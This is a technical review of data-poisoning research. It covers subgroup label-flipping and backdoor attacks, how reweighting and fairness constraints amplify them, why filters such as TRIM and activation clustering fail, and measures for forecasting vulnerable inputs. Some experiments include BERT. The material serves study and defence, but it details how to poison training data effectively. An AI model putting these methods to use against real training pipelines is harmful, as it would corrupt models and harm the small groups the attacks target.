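Some training methods deliberately increase the influence of groups on which a model does badly. If developers know which examples belong to a group, they can simply count each of them $w$ times. Doing so multiplies the group's poisoned and clean points alike, so the poisoning ratio stays the same, but it makes the surrounding data count for less. In the earlier example of a learner that minimises training errors, a subgroup of $m$ points with $R$ protective neighbours now fails when

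$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{R}{wm}$$

For a subgroup of 100 with 200 such neighbours, a weight of 10 lowers the required ratio from 3 to 1.2.

Developers often lack group annotations, so they have to guess which examples need more weight. Just Train Twice (JTT), one of the methods tested in *Like Oil and Water*, assumes these are the examples a simple model gets wrong. It first trains the heavily regularised network described above, then copies every misclassified training image many times and trains a second network on the enlarged set. On Waterbirds, JTT copied each misclassified image 100 times, and these images included nearly all of the poison.

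The attack began with about 96 poisoned images aimed at a group of roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, a poisoning ratio of less than 0.03. After JTT copied the poisoned images, the effective ratio was between 0.4 and 2.7, depending on how many correctly labelled images from that group it also copied. The paper doesn't report that number separately.

To isolate the effect of copying the poison, the researchers also ran JTT with the poison excluded from the copies by hand. They measured the attack's success as the relative loss of accuracy on the targeted group, so a fall from 90% to 45% would count as 50%. Excluding the poison from the copies reduced this loss from 31.4% to 0.8%. It also raised the lowest accuracy on any group from 61.6% to 82.3%, and overall accuracy from 66.0% to 90.8%. The attack targeted the largest group in the dataset, so the drop in overall accuracy under ordinary JTT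 would be easy to notice.

A second experiment compared JTT with ordinary training on CelebA. The task was to tell blond people from others, and the smallest group was blond men.

| Poison in training set | Loss on targeted group, ordinary / JTT | Accuracy on worst-served group, ordinary / JTT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% / 1.7% | 43.3% / 82.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% / 6.3% | 41.1% / 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% / 14.1% | 45.0% / 77.9% |
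| 2% | 0.3% / 46.8% | 45.6% / 48.2% |

The attack had almost no effect without JTT. With 2% poison, JTT made the attack highly effective and lost nearly all of its benefit for the worst-served group. AFR, a newer weighting method, had a milder effect. At 1% poison, the relative loss on the targeted group was 14.4% with AFR, compared with 5.3% under ordinary training. The paper's most striking figure, a rise in attack success from about 0% to over 97%, is for a backdoor attack on CelebA, not a subpopulation attack.

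These experiments show that weighting can make a weak attack on a large group succeed, but not how weighting changes the risk when the attacker targets a small group.

*Like Oil and Water* also offers a proof that loss-based methods can't separate poison from minority examples. The attacker flips labels in the group that the model classifies most confidently. If the model gives the correct labels in that group an average probability of 95%, it gives the false labels 5%. Under the paper's assumptions, the model gives the correct labels in every real group a higher average probability than that, so the poison looks even harder to learn than the hardest minority group.

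The theorem then gives a condition under which a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random minority example with probability at least $q$. If the average probabilities of their labels are $\mu_p$ and $\mu_c$, both groups must have a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{q}} - 1}\ \cdot\ \frac{\mu_c - \mu_p}{2}$$

For averages of 5% and 35% and $q = 0.9$, that is only 3.5 percentage points, and real predictions within a group usually vary far more. The conclusion also covers only methods that amplify everything above some loss. Such a method will amplify the poison if it amplifies the minority, but if the poison reliably had the higher loss, a second, higher cut-off could exclude it. The overlap measured on Waterbirds is stronger evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

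### Fairness constraints

Developers can also require a model to treat groups equally. One common requirement, equalized odds, is that the error rate for each true label be the same in every group. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that this requirement makes a model easier to poison. Their availability attack aims to lower overall accuracy, but does so by exploiting the smallest subgroup.

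Suppose that the training data has 100 positives from a minority, all classified correctly, and 1,000 from the majority. The attacker adds 100 positive minority records that the model can't get right without making many other errors. The minority's error rate on positives in the training data is now 50%, so a constraint that this rate be equal across the two groups forces the model to misclassify 500 of the majority's positives. On clean test data, the model makes no errors on the minority's positives and misclassifies half of the majority's, so the error rates differ by 0.5 even though they were equal in training.

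Chang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on Adult and on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. In the COMPAS experiments, 61% of the training data came from the white majority. The attacker could add only genuine records with their original labels. At each step, it chose the record that most increased a combination of the model's loss and unfairness. In the most effective attack, most of the chosen records came from Black people with the positive label, the smallest subgroup when the data is divided by race and label.

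The unconstrained model largely ignored the poisoned records, getting almost none of them right. A model with a tight fairness constraint got about 20% of them right when they amounted to a tenth of the clean data, and nearly 40% when they amounted to a fifth. At that level, its test accuracy was close to that of always giving the most common answer. The poison reduced accuracy more for the white majority in the constrained models, and more for the Black minority in the unconstrained model.

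Under attack, the constrained model also became less fair than the unconstrained one. With no attack, the largest difference in error rates between the groups on test data was 0.21 for the unconstrained model and 0.07 for the model with exact equalized odds. With poison equal to 10% of the clean data, the difference rose to 0.53 in the constrained model, but only to 0.26 in the unconstrained model under the standard attack against such models. Random label flipping hardly affected fairness, with a difference of 0.10 under the exact constraint, so the damage depended heavily on which records the attacker chose.

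These figures are averages over 100 runs, so chance is not a serious worry. However, Chang and colleagues removed from the training and test data the records that were hardest for a model to classify, and let the attacker use them. These records are unusually disruptive, so the damage might be smaller in an ordinary dataset.

Later work has made the picture more nuanced. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents a framework for attacks that can aim at accuracy, fairness or both. Konstantinov and Lampert proved in 2021 that there are datasets on which a small amount of poison can cost a fairness-constrained learner a large amount of accuracy, however it is designed, if it must choose from a fixed set of classifiers. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, showed that this depends on the definition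 of fairness once the learner may randomise some of its answers. If an attacker controls a fraction $\eta$ of the data, the unavoidable loss of overall accuracy is as follows, up to constant factors:

| Fairness requirement | What must be equal across groups | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share of positive answers | $\eta$ |
| Equal opportunity | accuracy among true positives | $\sqrt{\eta}$ |
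| Equalized odds | error rates for both true labels | can be large even for small $\eta$ |

Equalized odds is fragile because poisoning one small group can damage predictions for everyone. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data and the attacker adds a copy of each member with the opposite label. Any classifier now gives positive answers equally often to the group's examples labelled positive and those labelled negative, so its true and false positive rates there are equal. Equalized odds requires each of these rates to be the same in every group, so they must also equal each other in the remaining 99% of the data, where the classifier's answers can no longer depend on the true label.

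The result for demographic parity is good news for overall accuracy but not necessarily for small groups. Blum and colleagues prove that if a group makes up a share $r$ of the data, the attacker can change the share of its members who appear to receive positive answers by at most

$$\frac{\eta}{(1-\eta)\,r + \eta}$$

With 1% of the data poisoned, this is 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the data and 17 for a group that makes up 5%. A learner could compensate by randomising its answers for up to about 17% of the small group. That would affect less than 1% of all people, so overall accuracy would barely change, but all the added errors would be in the small group.

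### Discarding suspicious examples

Many defences try to find the poison and remove it before or during training. One of them, TRIM, assumes that poisoned examples have a high loss:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Calculate the loss on each training example.
3. Set aside the $p$ examples with the highest loss, where $p$ is the suspected number of poison points.
4. Retrain on the rest, then repeat from step 2 until the selection stops changing.

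Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM and SEVER on the worst-hit UTKFace clusters, using the last-layer model. SEVER removes examples that would change the model's parameters in unusual ways. Both defences received the exact number of poison points, which a real defender wouldn't know. Each cell below gives target damage in percentage points with no defence, with TRIM and with SEVER. Clusters are ranked separately for each ratio, so a column may contain different clusters.

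| α | Worst cluster | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 / 1 / −2 | 12 / 12 / 13 | 12 / 3 / 8 | 12 / −7 / −1 |
| 1 | 26 / 16 / 21 | 18 / 18 / 10 | 18 / 15 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 4 |
| 2 | 48 / −2 / 17 | 31 / 6 / 17 | 29 / 19 / 18 | 24 / 26 / 18 |

At a ratio of 2, TRIM removed all of the damage to the worst cluster and most of the damage to the second, but it did not reduce the damage to the fourth, which rose from 24 to 26 points. That rise is probably due to a single face, since the worst clusters have only around 40 test faces each. TRIM reduced the average damage over the four clusters from 33 to 12 points, and SEVER reduced it to 17.5.

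Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because the worst clusters from one training run would probably show less damage in a second run even without a defence. TRIM was less useful on IMDB, where it didn't reduce the damage to the most affected clusters in the smaller BERT model and reduced it by only about 8% in the fully fine-tuned one.

TRIM can fail because it removes the points with the highest loss under a model that was trained on the poison. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression on three artificial subgroups of 20 points each, where the attacker adds 30 mislabelled points to one subgroup. If the model still classifies that subgroup correctly, the 30 false labels have the highest loss and TRIM removes exactly those. If the model predicts the false label, the 20 correct labels have the highest loss, and TRIM can discard all of them, along with ten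 other points, leaving the subgroup with only false labels. In the illustration, TRIM removed real data as if it were poison and made the attack worse.

A small difference in the first model can therefore determine whether TRIM repairs a subgroup or completes the attack. Even when most of a subgroup's labels are false, correctly labelled neighbours can keep the model classifying it correctly, which may be why TRIM worked on two clusters at a ratio of 2. If so, TRIM should work less well on models that can isolate a subgroup from its neighbours, but no one has compared the same clusters under both kinds of model.

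Two filters designed for backdoors did no better. Activation clustering checks whether a model's internal representations of each class split into separate groups, and spectral signatures checks those representations for outliers. Jagielski and colleagues applied both to the most damaged cluster in each of two models, at a poisoning ratio of 1 on UTKFace and 2 on IMDB.

| Dataset and filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before / after |
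|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 / 18.8 |
| UTKFace, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 / 29.0 |
| IMDB, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 / 47.7 |
| IMDB, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 / 51.7 |

On IMDB, the spectral signatures defence found slightly less poison than discarding 15% of the data at random would on average. On UTKFace, activation clustering removed every poison point, yet most of the damage remained. The false labels can't have caused this remaining damage, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the loss of a quarter of the training data. That loss also lowered accuracy outside the cluster by 3.8 points.

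Filters can also harm small groups that nobody has attacked. *Like Oil and Water* tested EPIc, which repeatedly removes examples whose effect on training is unlike that of any others. On Waterbirds, EPIc removed nearly all of the poison, but it also removed most of the waterbirds on land and far fewer images from the large groups. Under the subpopulation attack, the lowest accuracy on any group was 55.3%, compared with 59.1% when the researchers prevented EPIc from removing minority images. That difference is small, given that the figures are averages of three runs with standard deviations of about 3 points.

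The paper's headline result for this harm, a drop from 55% to 41% on CelebA under a backdoor attack, comes from training on a random tenth of the dataset. The 14-point drop shrinks to 9 points with a fifth of the data, 4 with half and 2 with all of it. The smallest CelebA group has about 1,500 images in the full training set but only about 150 in the random tenth, so filtering may do much less harm when even rare groups have many examples.

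The harm was much greater in federated learning, where many users train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting changes. Defences in this setting discount changes that differ from most others. The defences tested in the paper lowered accuracy on the worst-served group by 24 to 55 points, and overall accuracy by at most 19. One of them, which takes the median of the users' changes, raised overall accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on the worst-served group by 23.7.

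Combining a filter with group weighting doesn't easily solve the problem. In an experiment on Waterbirds, the filter EPIc determined which images JTT should not copy. Reducing the success of a backdoor attack below 1% this way lowered the worst-served group's accuracy by more than 35 points. A perfect filter would have given the same protection and kept that group's accuracy above 80%.

A more promising approach is to give the defence some examples with trusted labels. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking the model on a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, since their proof that locally dependent learners can't be defended assumes no human input. *Like Oil and Water* proposes a trusted set that is balanced across groups. Existing defences of this kind use 10 to 1,000 clean examples, usually with the same mix of groups as the training data. A random set of 1,000 CelebA photographs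 would contain only about nine blond men, so developers would have to decide in advance which subgroups to protect and collect extra examples of them.

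## Can vulnerable inputs be identified before an attack?

Before an attack, the predictions a network makes while training on clean data show fairly well which individual images will resist poisoning, but they rank the vulnerability of the rest poorly. No one has tested this method on subgroups. Most of the evidence comes from a study that Xu and colleagues first posted in 2025 and revised in September 2026. Other researchers calculate how many false labels a prediction can withstand, mostly for linear models or networks that behave like them.

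### How much single images differ

Xu and colleagues used gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, to attack the first 100 test photographs of planes in CIFAR-10. They tried to make a network misclassify each plane as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. Each attack slightly altered 1% of the training images (500 of 50,000) and left their labels correct. They ran each attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

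Random variation between trials can't explain this. If every attack had a 78.94% chance of success in each trial, only about 15% would succeed all eight times, and about 1% would succeed three times or fewer.

An earlier workshop version, *Not All Samples Are Equal*, examined why some images are easier to poison than others. The revised paper also argues that researchers should report success rates on the images that are hardest to poison, because an average over random targets overstates how powerful attacks are.

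### Predictions during clean training

The main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of predictions that are correct over many training runs. Developers train the network $M$ times from different random starting points, for $N$ passes (epochs) over the clean data each time, and record its prediction on the test image after every epoch. If $k$ of these predictions match the image's true label, then

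$$\text{EPA} = \frac{k}{MN}$$

On CIFAR-10 the study used 100 runs of 40 epochs, or 4,000 predictions per image.

EPA requires the true label, which a developer may not have. The dominant prediction score (DPS) replaces it with whichever label the network predicts most often. Here is how the two measures would come out for three photographs of planes, with three runs of five epochs:

| Image | Predictions of plane / bird / ship | EPA | DPS |
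|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 / 1 / 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| B | 8 / 6 / 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| C | 2 / 0 / 13 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The scores differ only for image C, which the network consistently mistakes for a ship. Such cases are rare among images with a high DPS. The most frequent prediction was correct for 99.55% of images in the top 20% of the CIFAR-10 test set by DPS, compared with 80.24% of all test images.

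### What training history predicted

In each class, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 images with the highest EPA to the 50 with the lowest. They also tested transfer learning, keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only a new last layer on 2,500 images. For these tests they used two other attacks, Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope, which alter training images so that the network represents them much like the target.

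| Targets and attack | Poisoned share | Success, high EPA | Success, low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes, gradient matching | 1% | 47.28% | 93.83% |
| Dogs, gradient matching | 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Dogs, gradient matching | 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| Dogs, gradient matching | 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Dogs, gradient matching | 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| Last layer only, Feature Collision | 1% | 1.2% | 28.4% |
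| Last layer only, Bullseye Polytope | 1% | 49.8% | 94.7% |

On dogs, EPA made almost no difference at 1% poison because nearly every attack succeeded, and a gap between high- and low-EPA images appeared only with less poison. More poison did not close the gap in a further test on ten high-EPA images. Raising the share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%.

Clean networks already misclassify some low-EPA images. One car had an EPA of 0.0275, meaning that fewer than 3% of the network's predictions for it were correct. An attacker who wants only an error doesn't need poison for such an image. This overlap can't explain the gap on planes, because an attack in this study succeeds only if the network predicts one particular wrong class. A clean network predicts only one class per image, so at most one in nine attacks could succeed without poison, and the success rate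 on the remaining attacks would still be about 93%. The last-layer experiments avoid the problem because they included only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training.

In a separate comparison, the attacker tried to make the network classify planes as birds. The attack succeeded on 46.8% of high-EPA planes, whose average EPA was 0.9955, and on 90.5% of planes with an average EPA of 0.9249. Those averages correspond to about 18 and 300 errors in the 4,000 predictions. Resistance to poisoning therefore seems to be concentrated among images that the network almost never gets wrong. Another network, VGG-13, showed a similar pattern in two gradient-matching tests, where the attack succeeded on 9% and 22% of high-EPA images, but on 97% and 78% of images in the middle of the range.

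The network's final confidence didn't predict these results. It was 0.9985 on the resistant planes and 0.9999 on the vulnerable ones. However, Xu and colleagues chose the vulnerable planes from those with a final confidence above 0.98, so confidence could vary only slightly. The comparison shows that EPA contains information that confidence lacks, but not that confidence is useless across all images.

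EPA did much worse on a random sample. Over 200 planes, its correlation with the success rate was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope, so it explained about 2% and 26% of the variation. For DPS the correlations were −0.095 and −0.390, and the first is too weak to distinguish from zero with 200 images. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it understates a relationship in which only the steadiest images are hard to poison. Even so, EPA could not have reliably ranked most of these planes by their vulnerability to gradient matching.

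EPA failed to identify the most vulnerable images on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In three of four tests, attacks succeeded least often on the images with the lowest EPA. In one test, the success rates were 65.6% for high EPA, 84.4% for the middle and 25.0% for low EPA. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images. They also used eight training runs instead of 100 and took all the targets from one class. Another possible reason is that the attacker needs one specific wrong answer. That may be hard to get for an image whose prediction keeps changing among dozens of classes, even if the image is easy to misclassify.

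### Poisoning distance and the budget bound

EPA gives an image the same score whichever wrong class the attacker wants, so Xu and colleagues propose two more measures that take that class into account.

Poisoning distance is the size of the smallest single training step that makes a clean network give the attacker's answer. Write $f(x;\, w)$ for the answer that a network with parameters $w$ gives on the image $x$. Let $w_c$ be the parameters of the clean network, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the target image when it carries the attacker's label $y_p$. The gradient is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way:

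$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}$$

A simple search finds $\delta$ by trying larger and smaller steps. It needs only the trained network, so someone who downloads a model can run the search without the training data.

For a linear classifier with hinge loss, a step of size $\eta$ towards the label +1 raises the total by $\eta(\lVert x\rVert^2 + 1)$. An input with a total of −2 and a squared length of 3 therefore has a poisoning distance of 0.5. This calculation uses no other training points, although they strongly affect how hard an attack is.

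The second measure, the budget bound, does include the clean data. It comes from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Training can settle on a given set of parameters $w_p$ only if the gradients from the clean data and from the poison cancel out. One poison point can contribute only so much, so the poison must make up at least a share

$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\ g(D_c)\rangle}{W((c-1)/e)},\ 0\right\}$$

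Here $g(D_c)$ is the average gradient on the clean data at $w_p$, $c$ is the number of classes, and $W$ is Lambert's function, the solution of $We^W = z$. The numerator measures how fast the clean loss would rise if all the parameters grew in proportion. With ten classes, the denominator is about 1.1. Xu and colleagues set $w_p$ to the parameters after the step above.

For each true class in CIFAR-10, the paper then compares the wrong answer that was hardest to produce with the one that was easiest. For ships, attacks succeeded 67% of the time for the hardest answer and 93% for the easiest, and the hardest had the larger average poisoning distance, as expected (0.119 versus 0.085). Each of the two measures ordered the answers correctly for eight of the ten classes, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The paper attributes the anomalies to nearly equal success rates in classes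 such as cats and dogs. That can't explain horses, for which both measures got the order wrong even though the success rates were 69% and 87%.

Within groups of similar EPA, both measures separated easy from hard images better than EPA did. But the budget bound applies to only one set of parameters, and another set could produce the same error with less poison, so the bound doesn't guarantee that an image is safe. Its averages ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, well below the 1% that the attackers used, so it couldn't rule out the attacks that failed.

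### Why training history can work where clean accuracy fails

Rose and colleagues found that a linear classifier's clean accuracy and clean loss on a subgroup did not predict how hard that subgroup was to attack. This finding and the results on EPA can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other.

Clean loss and final confidence each describe a single trained model, whereas EPA draws on many. If a network misclassifies an image late in some training runs, then some model fits the clean data about as well as usual and already gets that image wrong. When the error is the one the attacker wants, that model is a good target model with a small model loss difference, which was the only property that predicted difficulty for Rose and colleagues. EPA may therefore work because it sometimes reveals such models. It can't rule them out, because training reaches only a few of the models that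 would fit the data.

This limits its use for subgroups. A linear support vector machine ends up with essentially the same boundary on every run. In the earlier example with five groups in a row, every fully trained model would classify both the end and middle groups correctly, even though attacking the middle group takes five times as much poison.

The studies also selected their cases differently. Rose and colleagues dropped the subgroups that the clean model mostly misclassified and looked for a correlation across the rest. Xu and colleagues' largest contrasts come from the two extremes of each class. Their correlation for gradient matching was also weak across a random sample of planes.

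The attacks also differ. Xu and colleagues changed pixels, kept the labels correct and aimed at one known image. Label flipping has to affect many inputs that the attacker has never seen, and averaging EPA over a subgroup wouldn't show whether its members fail together. Suppose 20 clean networks all misclassify the same 20 members of a subgroup of 100. The average accuracy is 80%, and no network gets half of the subgroup wrong. If instead 16 networks classify every member correctly and the other four misclassify every member, the average is still 80%, but four networks already do what the attacker wants. A better measure for subgroups would be the share of clean networks that misclassify at least half of the members, though no study seems to have tested it.

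### Counting the labels an attacker must flip

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many training labels an attacker would have to change to change a prediction. It does this for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like simpler models known as kernel methods. With two classes and strong enough regularisation, such a network takes a weighted vote of the training labels, in which each label counts in proportion to a fixed measure of similarity between its example and the test input.

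The best attack is then simply to flip the heaviest supporting labels first. Suppose three labels support the current answer with weights of 6, 5 and 4, and a fourth opposes it with a weight of 2, so the total is 6 + 5 + 4 − 2 = 13. Flipping the heaviest label lowers the total by 12, to 1. Flipping the next one lowers it to −9 and changes the answer, so the attacker needs two flips. If all members of a subgroup had equal weight and all other points had zero weight, the calculation would reduce to the majority argument.

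The members' counts also give a guarantee for the subgroup. To get half of 120 members misclassified, an attacker must change the answer for at least 60 of them, which takes at least as many flips as the 60th-lowest count. The true number could be much higher, because the flips that work best against one member may do little against another.

On CIFAR-10, some predictions withstood up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. An ensemble of ten such models, each trained on a tenth of the data, protected the median correctly classified image against 219 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report results over whole test sets, so it isn't known which classes or subgroups are protected against the fewest flips. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The CIFAR-10 network also had no nonlinear step, so it was in effect a linear classifier on features from a pretrained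 network.

An attacker must use one set of label flips against the whole subgroup, so a joint calculation would give a tighter answer. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) provides one for entire test sets, but according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, that method can handle only a few hundred labelled examples.

For ordinary linear classifiers, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, define robustness as the fewest labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits every label and gives the attacker's answer on the test point. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no fast method is known that always works, and instead calculate a range:

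1. For the lower limit, they split the training data into parts, solve the problem exactly in each part and add up the results.
2. For the upper limit, they add more copies of the test point, with the attacker's label, than there are training points. They then train a classifier and count its errors on the original data.

On a census dataset with 80,136 training records, the average upper limit was 2,542 labels, about 3% of the data. The average lower limit was 87 and the median was zero, so for most people the method can't rule out an attack with very few flips. The range is also of little use for comparing people, because any linear classifier makes some errors on clean census data, and the definition counts these as labels to change for every target. Nearly 60% of test points had an upper limit of around 3%, which may mostly reflect this shared minimum. Subtracting the ordinary classifier's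 errors would give a more useful number, similar to the model loss difference.

The upper limit also doesn't provide a reliable way to attack. When Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues changed the chosen labels and retrained, the classifier gave the desired answer for only about 33% of the census test points. An older method that uses influence functions found a set of labels to change for only 19% of the points, and its changes produced the desired answer in 7% of cases.

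Influence functions can estimate the effect of removing training examples without retraining the model. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that they tend to underestimate this effect when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. They propose a corrected version that takes little more computation. If the same bias applies to flipped labels, forecasts based on ordinary influence functions would underestimate how vulnerable subgroups are.

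### Predictions about whole groups

Studies of whole classes and demographic groups mostly identify risk factors and don't test predictions of which ones are vulnerable. *RPP* (2026) reports that classes with few examples are easier to attack when the training data are unbalanced, but its experiments use backdoor attacks.

How easily a model can tell a group apart from other inputs may be a more relevant predictor of the group's vulnerability. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), researchers predicted lung cancer from numerical summaries of CT scans and flipped a growing share of the labels for one sex. The difference in error rates between men and women rose almost to 1 with the original summaries, but never exceeded 0.046 with summaries altered to hide the patient's sex. This supports the idea that an attack stays within a group only if the model can distinguish that group. A developer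 could test for this beforehand by training a simple classifier to recognise the group from the model's internal representation. An attack could still do considerable harm when the difference between the sexes is small, because if the model can't tell men from women, false labels for men could damage predictions for both equally.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) found the vulnerable groups by attacking each one and comparing the results. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays after changing the labels of between 5% and 100% of one group's pneumonia cases to "no finding", and repeated this for each of 17 groups defined by sex, age or both. Their vulnerability score measures how quickly a group's rate of missed cases diverges from the overall rate as the share of false labels grows, so it differs from both target damage and attack difficulty.

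By this score, women (3.91) were slightly more vulnerable than men (3.59). Among the combined groups, males under 20 scored highest, at 3.16, and females under 20 scored lowest, at −0.18. Yet when the attacker poisoned the young males, the young females scored 2.45, so false labels on the males apparently harmed them more than false labels on themselves. A forecast based only on the targeted group would miss this effect. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that the score can be wrong for small groups, so the result may be partly noise.

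### What a defender could compute today

Simulated attacks are the most direct test for a developer who knows which groups matter. They require a lot of computation (the X-ray study needed more than 500 training runs), and they cover only the attacks the developer thinks to try. For a linear classifier, or a new last layer on a fixed network, the developer can estimate the model loss difference for thousands of subgroups. For a large network, the least computationally demanding option is to train several copies on clean data and check how often each group fails as a whole. For single images, poisoning distance requires even less computation. It took 1.3 seconds to calculate for all nine wrong answers in CIFAR-10, but no one has adapted it to groups.

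Each of these forecasts applies to a particular model. Gupta and colleagues found that models with more parameters are more vulnerable to subpopulation poisoning, so a subgroup that looks safe in tests on a small model may not be safe in a larger one.

The forecasts based on training history also require clean data. If the attack has already happened, every new training run will include the poison. An input that the attack succeeded on may then get the same wrong answer in nearly every run, which gives it a high DPS and makes it look robust. EPA would reveal the problem only if the developer has a true label for that input from a trusted source.

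A good forecast would still help developers decide what to monitor. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) illustrates this with models that generate images. Poisoning one class barely changed the average image quality but clearly lowered the quality of that class's images. A defender who knew which class to watch could detect the attack. With ten classes, however, there are 90 ways to replace one class with another, and the paper argues that random variation across so many comparisons would hide the effect.
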